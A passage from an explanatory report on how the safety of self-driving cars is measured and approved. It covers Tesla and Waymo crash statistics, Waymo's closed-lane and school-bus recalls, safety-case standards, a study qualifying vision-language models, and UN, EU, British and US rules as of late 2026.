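crash rate = (1 / 1,000) × (1 − 0.999) = 1 per million miles

That is about a quarter of the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Without the supervisor, the same software would crash 1,000 times per million miles, about 250 times the human rate.

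The record can also hide an improvement. If a new release makes an error only once every 10,000 miles, the supervisor has less to do and may pay less attention. If the supervisor now catches only 99% of errors, the crash rate is still one per million miles, although the software makes a tenth as many errors.

California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a light vehicle can begin driverless testing, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The system that errs every 1,000 miles would make about 50 errors over that distance but would still have a 95% chance of finishing without a crash. A log of takeovers would reveal the errors immediately. The state also asks for a safety case, so a company can't qualify on mileage alone.

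### Tesla's supervised figures

Tesla publishes the largest body of supervised data. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have one every 2.2 million miles, according to EV Insider (2026). The collision rate with FSD is therefore 59% lower.

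Tesla also compares its cars with a US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman objects that this average represents cars more than 12 years old, and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery". Tesla accepts that reporting differences may skew the US average either way, but says the benefit is "clear and undeniable" and is most obvious in the comparison with manually driven Teslas.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes most differences between vehicles, but not differences in where people drive. Suppose Teslas have 0.1 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.6 elsewhere, in both supervised and manual driving. If 42% of supervised miles and 70% of manual miles are off the highway, the overall rates are 0.31 and 0.45. Supervised driving then appears to have 31% fewer major collisions per mile, even though it is no safer on either kind of road.

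Tesla has partly answered this objection in *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions. The studies separate results by road type and still find 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas, so road type can't explain the whole difference. But drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they may avoid it in heavy rain or at a junction where it has failed before.

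Changes in the mix of roads can also distort comparisons over time. Motorhead (2026) argues in an investor newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that FSD's record got worse during 2026. The newsletter also reports that the share of supervised miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. With the rates in the example, that shift alone would raise the collision rate by 11%.

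### Tesla's driverless figures

The figures for Tesla's robotaxis are much smaller and harder to interpret. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. Over that distance, the average driver would have about four minor collisions by Tesla's own figure, or 1.6 by a federal estimate. Fortune concluded that the fleet crashed up to eight times as often as human drivers.

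That comparison probably overstates the difference, because companies must report incidents that a human driver might not. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of reported incidents across companies were serious enough for the police. At that rate, about three of the 14 would count. The true number is probably higher, because their sample included years when the federal threshold for reporting was lower.

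In July, Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" means serious enough for a police report, human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of covering that distance without such an incident.

Tesla's first driverless safety report, from October, is stronger evidence. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities with no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments.

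When no events are observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is three. If Tesla's benchmark is right, its injury-crash rate is therefore at least 67% below the human rate, and its airbag rate at least 25% below. Teoh and colleagues used a lower human rate for Waymo's cities, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had between four and five injury crashes over the same distance, and the reduction could be as small as 35%.

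By 2 December, Tesla was claiming 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, because otherwise the fleet would have driven more than twice its entire October total in about six weeks.

### Fleet data or driverless miles?

Tesla argues for fleet data by citing nearly two billion supervised miles in 2025 alone, on every class of road, which is enough to measure fairly rare collisions. Waymo says nothing replaces driverless miles, because human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over" situations that the car would have to handle alone without them.

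The two companies are partly answering different questions. Tesla's data are direct evidence of whether a driver with FSD crashes less often than a driver without it. They don't show how often the car would crash without a driver's supervision, because that depends on how many crashes the drivers prevented. Tesla's published collision rate is compatible with FSD alone having about 0.4 major collisions per million miles, if drivers prevent one for each one that happens, or about 19, if they prevent 99.

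Waymo is right that only driverless miles measure a driverless crash rate. But supervised miles are a safer way to find faults, provided that someone records and studies the takeovers. If the car starts to drive into a construction crew, the supervisor can steer it away.

### Near misses on the road

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and counting them requires no supervisor. One measure is time to collision, which NAVSIM also uses in its score:

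time to collision = distance to the other road user / closing speed

If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 12 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. Time to collision does not capture the risk when two road users are close but not on course to collide. For example, a car that passes half a metre from a road worker at 25 m/s may never have a short time to collision.

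Hard braking is easier to record. California counts a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A full stop from 15 m/s at 4.9 m/s² therefore doesn't count, although braking at 6 m/s² for half a second does. The rule also excludes roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, where almost half of the Waymo crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened. Companies have to report these events only for vehicles with a testing permit, so a commercial driverless service is exempt.

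Some evidence suggests that hard braking leads to crashes. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators examined Cruise after its vehicles braked hard and were hit from behind, and the company recalled its software. Tesla's *Safety Score* uses a person's driving habits to predict collisions per million miles. The formula applies to driving without FSD, and there is no reason to assume that it works for software. Software may often brake hard for a different reason than an inattentive person does, such as mistaking shadows for obstacles.

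In Tesla's exemption studies, cars using FSD had 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events than manually driven Teslas, but only 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. A developer who assumed that collisions fell as much as emergency braking would have overestimated FSD's safety benefit.

Fewer hard stops can also mean worse driving, because a car that never detects a child and narrowly misses them adds nothing to the count, whereas braking hard for the child would have added one event.

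### Blocked roads and remote help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. None of this would appear in a crash rate, although blocking a fire engine can lead to deaths.

California's new rules require reports of "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. The report must give the duration and state whether the car blocked emergency crews or railway tracks. A car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't meet the definition. The rules may therefore miss most of what happened in the power cut, since the California State Assembly says that Waymo's cars ultimately completed their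 trips. The report's listed contents also don't include whether passengers were inside, so the reports may not show how often people are stranded.

The rules require staff to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and companies to direct their cars to leave a closed-off area within two minutes of an official message. The share of calls and messages answered or acted on within these limits would be a simple measure to publish, but Waymo's public safety comparisons cover crashes and don't include it.

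The number of requests for remote help per 1,000 miles could also be a measure. California distinguishes a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving, from a remote assistant, who only gives the car information or a new goal. A car that often needs a remote driver is less autonomous than it looks with nobody in the driver's seat. The new reports don't count requests for assistance, and Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash data don't separate the two roles.

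A car that makes fewer requests for help can be more dangerous than one that makes more. Suppose two cars each meet ten closed lanes. The first asks for help every time and waits. The second never asks, and it handles eight correctly but drives into the other two.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo said the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

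The fault returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

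On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It filed two recalls on 19 November, but by the end of the month it still had no final fix for the problem with closed lanes.

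Waymo says none of the autumn freeway events caused a collision or an injury. Most existing measures would therefore have given no warning.

| Measure | What it would have recorded |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | Nothing, since no car crashed, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways |
| NAVSIM's road-boundary check | A pass, since a closed lane is still road surface |
| Hard braking | Nothing, if the cars kept their speed |
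| Immobilizations | Nothing for a car that drove on, but possibly an event for one that stopped at the cones |
| Calls for remote help | Nothing, if the car didn't recognise the closure |
| Police notices | Only the cases that an officer saw |

The notices in the last row are a new way for California police to record a violation by a driverless car. An officer leaves the notice in the vehicle, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalties. A count of notices therefore depends on police noticing violations and companies passing the notices on.

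Takeovers during supervised freeway testing could have exposed the fault before April, if the test cars met enough closures. So could staged closures on a track or in simulation. After April, the plainest warning was the number of entries itself, which Waymo's internal safety committee was already reviewing. What was missing was a rate:

entry rate = closures entered / closures encountered

Miles are a poor denominator for closure entries, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Its July recall filing describes the fix but doesn't give the rate of entries per closure before or after it. The counts of 13 events in spring and 11 in autumn are not enough to tell whether the fix helped, because the number of closures the cars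 met may have changed.

The second November recall, by contrast, followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A crash report could therefore expose this fault, but only after the crash. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 6 November.

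### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still extended, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it slowed down.

Waymo said it had corrected the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating the collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica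 in January.

Schools in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing withholds the national total. Even with that total, calculating a rate would require the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. Austin's 19 violations would be a rate of 1.9% if Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 stopped buses there, but about 0.02% if they encountered 100,000. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require their rate on the same streets.

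Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

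## Combining the evidence into a decision to release

Simulated drives, track tests and supervised miles each help to show whether a car is fit to drive without a person, and someone has to decide from all of them. Developers and regulators increasingly organise that decision as a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A claim is a statement about the car, such as that it stops for pedestrians. The evidence is a set of test results or records, and the argument is the reasoning for why those results are enough to support the claim.

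### A safety case for an invented robotaxi

Suppose a company called Larch wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its top claim is that release 8 of its software poses no unreasonable risk when driving passengers in the city centre, on roads with limits up to 40 mph, in any weather except snow and thick fog. The claim names the release, the place and the conditions because evidence about another release or city might not apply. Larch divides this claim into six smaller ones.

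| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Larch knows the hazards in this city | Hazard analysis, local crash records, 3 million recorded miles | Hazards that never appeared in the recordings |
| The software handles those hazards | 50,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians, 5 collisions; 100 on a track, none | The simulator may be easier than the road |
| A broken part won't cause a crash | Engineers disconnect sensors and computers on a track | A dirty camera may pass for a working one |
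| The cars will crash less than human drivers | 2 million supervised miles, one minor crash | Supervisors may have prevented other crashes |
| Remote staff and police can move a stuck car | Drills and call logs | No drill covered a city-wide power cut |
| Larch will find and correct new faults | Incident reviews, written rules for stopping the service | The managers who would lose revenue decide whether to stop |

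A reviewer would probably challenge the pedestrian tests first. Five collisions in 50,000 simulated encounters is a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 100 track encounters produced no collisions, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, 300 times as high, so the low figure depends almost entirely on the simulator. The reviewer would also ask whether the program that judged the simulated drives shares a base model with the driver. Larch could pair more simulated encounters with real ones, measure emergency braking on wet roads, or keep the cars on slower streets and make a weaker claim.

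A safety case can mislead even if every result in it is true, because the company chooses which results to present. A good reviewer therefore also asks for the results of tests that went badly.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's top claim is also the absence of unreasonable risk. Its safety staff have published twelve criteria for approving a software release, including collision avoidance, the predicted collision rate, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obstruction of traffic, cybersecurity and the handling of problems on the road.

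Different release criteria rely on different kinds of evidence. To test collision avoidance, engineers stage dangerous encounters on closed courses and in simulation, and compare the software with Waymo's model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. To predict the collision rate, they run the new software in simulation through miles that the fleet has already driven. They then check the predictions against driving on the road, which also reveals problems that nobody thought to simulate.

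Waymo says it adds "expert human judgment" and safety governance to these measurements. Some judgement is unavoidable because the criteria can conflict. For example, a new release might lower the predicted number of collisions by 10% but triple the number of blocked roads. A single weighted score would make the decision automatic, but it would have the same faults as the weighted scores in earlier sections. With separate criteria, someone has to make the decision and be accountable for it.

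Waymo discloses the criteria, many of its test methods and, after release, its crash data. It doesn't disclose the thresholds, the results for each release or how often its reviewers have rejected one. A company has a reason to keep its thresholds private, since publishing them would reveal how many injuries it accepts. But without the thresholds and results, failures are hard to interpret. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests had missed the fault or reviewers had measured it and judged it small enough to allow the release.

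### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers the safety case. It lists the topics a case has to address, from sensors to maintenance, and requires an independent assessment. Developers also have to keep checking the case against events on the road. Koopman, who criticised Tesla's crash comparison, led the drafting. The standard applies to a VLA as well as to older software because its requirements don't depend on how the software works. It sets no minimum level of driving performance, though, so a well-organised case can still contain weak evidence.

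ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard on hazards that arise when nothing is broken, sorts driving scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers try to make hazardous scenes safer and to discover the unknown ones, and they can estimate how incomplete their list of hazards is. If a fleet has logged 1,000 hazardous events, and 20 types of event have occurred only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is roughly 20/1,000, or 2%, by the Good–Turing estimate. This figure depends on how the engineers define a type, and it misses failures unrelated to the scene, such as Alpamayo's reactions to misspelt text.

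ISO 34502 (2022) describes scenario tests for automated driving on motorways. Engineers start from basic disturbances, such as a car cutting in, low sun or a slippery surface, and vary speeds, gaps and other properties within reasonably foreseeable limits. They then ask whether a competent and careful human could have avoided a collision.

A list of scene properties can cover the foreseeable situations in a domain, but not every way in which an open-ended model might misread them. The list contains only the properties that engineers thought of, while a VLA takes in the whole image and may react to the picture on the side of a lorry. The people who write the rules have similar trouble deciding what to list. In May 2026, experts finalising the UN regulation on automated driving discussed whether "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond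 to insects, according to meeting records from GlobalAutoRegs. The number of scenes is a smaller obstacle. Ten properties with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations, and at 20 seconds per scene, 1,000 simulators in parallel could run them all in a little over two days.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024 for AI in road vehicles, developers are expected to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and argue from the results that the component is safe enough. Safety engineers normally trace each requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it. In conventional code, they can trace "stop for a pedestrian on a crossing" to particular functions and their tests. They can't trace it to particular weights in a network with ten billion parameters, because no known group of weights carries out that requirement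 and nothing else.

Developers can instead trace the requirement to a set of training scenes with pedestrians on crossings, a separate test set, and an onboard rule that rejects any path through a pedestrian. The rule is the strongest of these links because engineers can read it, but it works only if the system's list of detected objects includes the pedestrian. The training set shows what the developer tried to teach the network, and the test set shows how the network did on a sample.

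### A proposal for qualifying vision-language models

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* that driving features built on vision-language models fall outside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because these standards give little concrete guidance on verifying such features. They propose a qualification test that a developer would run before choosing a model, and a check that runs while the car drives.

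This black-box test used 1,000 daytime front-camera images of Boston from nuScenes, which the researchers relabelled by hand because earlier work had found errors in the original labels. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA to list the road users and traffic lights in each image, using a fixed vocabulary and one entry per object. A program then compared the lists with the labels, allowing for synonyms, and counted the objects each model had missed or invented. Fixed labels and matching rules make the scoring repeatable, which isn't guaranteed when a language model acts as judge.

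The design has several gaps. The model gives no positions, so if it misses the car ahead and reports a nonexistent one elsewhere, its answer of "car, car" still counts as fully correct. Its instructions also exclude pedestrians on the pavement, even a child about to run into the road. The vocabulary has no word for a traffic cone or a police officer, the subjects of Waymo's two November recalls.

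Even if the images contained 200 pedestrians in the road and a model found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5% because the sample is small. Whether that is low enough depends on what the planner does with the list. The method is a reasonable way to reject a poor model early, and it would supply one piece of evidence for a safety case, at the level of Larch's second claim.

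### The rules in December 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China. The United States and China both voted for the regulation, but each country decides whether to put it into national law. According to the European Commission (2025), the 1958 members have six months to object to a new regulation. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that a UN official expects No. 185 to enter into force in January 2027.

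The draft UNECE rules on automated driving systems apply from Level 3 upwards. Manufacturers test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and submit a safety case to an approval authority or assessor. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that they must also show that their test methods, including their simulators, are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate said the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests.

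How closely a simulator has to match reality is less settled. The earliest that countries may adopt guidance on applying the rules is March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate workshop on virtual testing in other UN vehicle rules used No. 185 as one starting point but did not settle credibility levels or safety margins. Until authorities agree on these, one could accept a simulator that another would reject. Because members recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer would then have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

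The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Under these rules, manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it is credible. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not finished the rules under it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles, such as obeying traffic law and responding safely to the emergency services. Ministers would weigh these principles, using evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The consultation closed in September. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the expected date for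 the full framework.

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates afterwards. Claims Journal reported in July, in *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. States such as California also require permits and a safety case.

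A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require safety cases nationally and create a database of crashes and mileage, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The mileage would let outsiders calculate crash rates for every company. At a hearing on the draft, the director of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit their safety cases to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reported. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

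China told the UN forum that it was willing to implement the global rules. Its automated cars have so far reached public roads through government pilot programmes, in which carmakers follow test plans that ministries have approved.

| | Who tests | Does simulation count? | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer; an authority reviews the case | Yes, if the manufacturer shows it is credible | Same outcomes for any design |
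| EU | Manufacturer and approval authority | Yes, on the same condition | Same outcomes for any design |
| Britain | Developer; ministers authorise | Yes, with track and road evidence | No separate principle |
| United States | Manufacturer | No federal rule on the matter | No federal rule |
| China | Carmaker, under government supervision | Yes, in the global rules it voted for | Same outcomes for any design, in those rules |

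A UN group is working on a reference document about AI in vehicles, due in June 2027. Britain considered a principle on explainability but left the matter to other parts of its framework. For now, a developer that uses a VLA has to meet the same requirements as one that uses separate modules. Requiring the same outcomes from both is sensible, but each authority has to work out for itself what extra evidence a VLA needs.

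### What an old record says about a new release

A safety case describes one release, and developers replace releases often. A new release can be much less safe than the old one even if it drives almost identically. For example, a fleet's old release might have had 70 injury crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. The developer then retrains the network, and on a random sample of recorded trips, the new release drives differently in only one mile in 1,000. If it has one injury crash in every 1,000 of those changed miles, where the old release had none, the rate rises by one crash per million miles, from 0.7 to 1.7.

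Developers limit this risk by regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on the new release to check that nothing has got worse. For example, the old release might collide in 20 of 10,000 difficult saved scenes and the new one in 14, a 30% reduction. Comparing the results scene by scene might show that the new release avoids 12 of the old collisions but causes 6 new ones. If each of these 18 changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, a result at least this good would occur about 12% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The six new collisions deserve more attention than the total, especially if all of them involve roadworks. Regression tests can't reveal a new fault in a kind of scene that nobody saved.

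Engineers can combine the two road records by giving the old miles a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = (w × old crashes + new crashes) / (w × old miles + new miles)

After 4 million miles, the new release has had six injury crashes. If the old release's record is given full weight, the estimated rate is 76/104 = 0.73 injury crashes per million miles. With a weight of 0.1 it is 13/14 = 0.93, and with no weight it is 6/4 = 1.5. At the old rate, six or more crashes would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the new miles alone don't show which estimate is best. The weight is a judgement about how similar the two releases are, and a safety case should state it openly.

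More driving helps with common events. If the fleet covers 4 million miles a week, it reaches 10 million in two and a half weeks. Seven or fewer injury crashes over that distance would rule out a doubling of the old release's rate with 95% confidence, although a release exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 60% chance of passing. Serious crashes take much longer to assess. If the old release had one in 100 million miles, ruling out a doubling would take 150 million miles without any, or almost nine months. The developer will probably have replaced the release by then, so the evidence about serious crashes with the current software comes mostly from earlier releases and from tests.

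A staged rollout reduces the harm a bad release can do. On 5% of the fleet, the flawed release in the first example would cause about one injury crash every three weeks, instead of seven a week. Learning would also be slower, because the release would take 50 weeks to drive 10 million miles.

How much evidence a developer needs to renew depends on what has changed. After retraining a model, the developer has to rerun the regression and simulation tests. A new base model also weakens the argument that the car will handle unfamiliar scenes as before, and miles driven with the old model should count for less. A new city or sensor requires new evidence even if the weights stay the same. Waymo says it puts retrained models through simulation and then through its safety framework.

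The UN working party on automated vehicles held that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval also needs approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Repeating the whole process for every version would keep known faults on the road while the authority reviewed the fixes. Approving fixes too easily is also risky. Waymo's closed-lane fault, for example, came back after the June update.

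### How safe is safe enough

Deciding whether to release a system requires a safety standard to judge the evidence against, and people disagree about how high that standard should be. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three options: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

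The argument for using the average human driver as the benchmark is that delaying release leads to avoidable deaths and injuries. If human drivers injure 1,000 people a year on some set of roads and robotaxis would injure 800, each year of delay means 200 more injuries. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and improving on it can still leave some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year in a district, and robotaxis would injure 35 and 15. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 50, but injuries to cyclists would rise by half. To prevent this, the British draft includes a principle against disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group.

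The Department for Transport chose a "careful and competent" driver as its standard, a term also used in the UN regulation. It considers this stricter than the average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics call it unambitious for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because British fleets are too small to provide enough data, local crash records are uneven, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise.

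Instead, the department plans to judge behaviour, much as a driving examiner does. It expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. An examiner can judge a person from a short test because someone who notices pedestrians on one street will nearly always notice them on the next. A short test is weaker evidence about a network. For example, the vision-language models that failed to swap left for right when researchers mirrored the road could have passed many ordinary steering tests. Behavioural tests of a VLA therefore need far more variety than a human driving test, including changes that no person would find difficult.

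Besides comparing the system with a human driver, the UN rules require that it pose no unreasonable risk. This requirement covers faults that human drivers rarely have, such as a whole fleet stopping in a power cut. It also covers a car that crashes less often than people do but drives past stopped school buses, because the risk to children is hard to call reasonable if the developer could correct the fault. But the rules set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so two competent reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree.

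Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Fixed tests would provide that certainty and treat all manufacturers alike, but developers could also train their systems on the tests. Training on PDMS has already raised some planners' scores while worsening behaviour that PDMS does not measure. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the competencies and keeping the test scenes secret, or by changing the scenes for every application.
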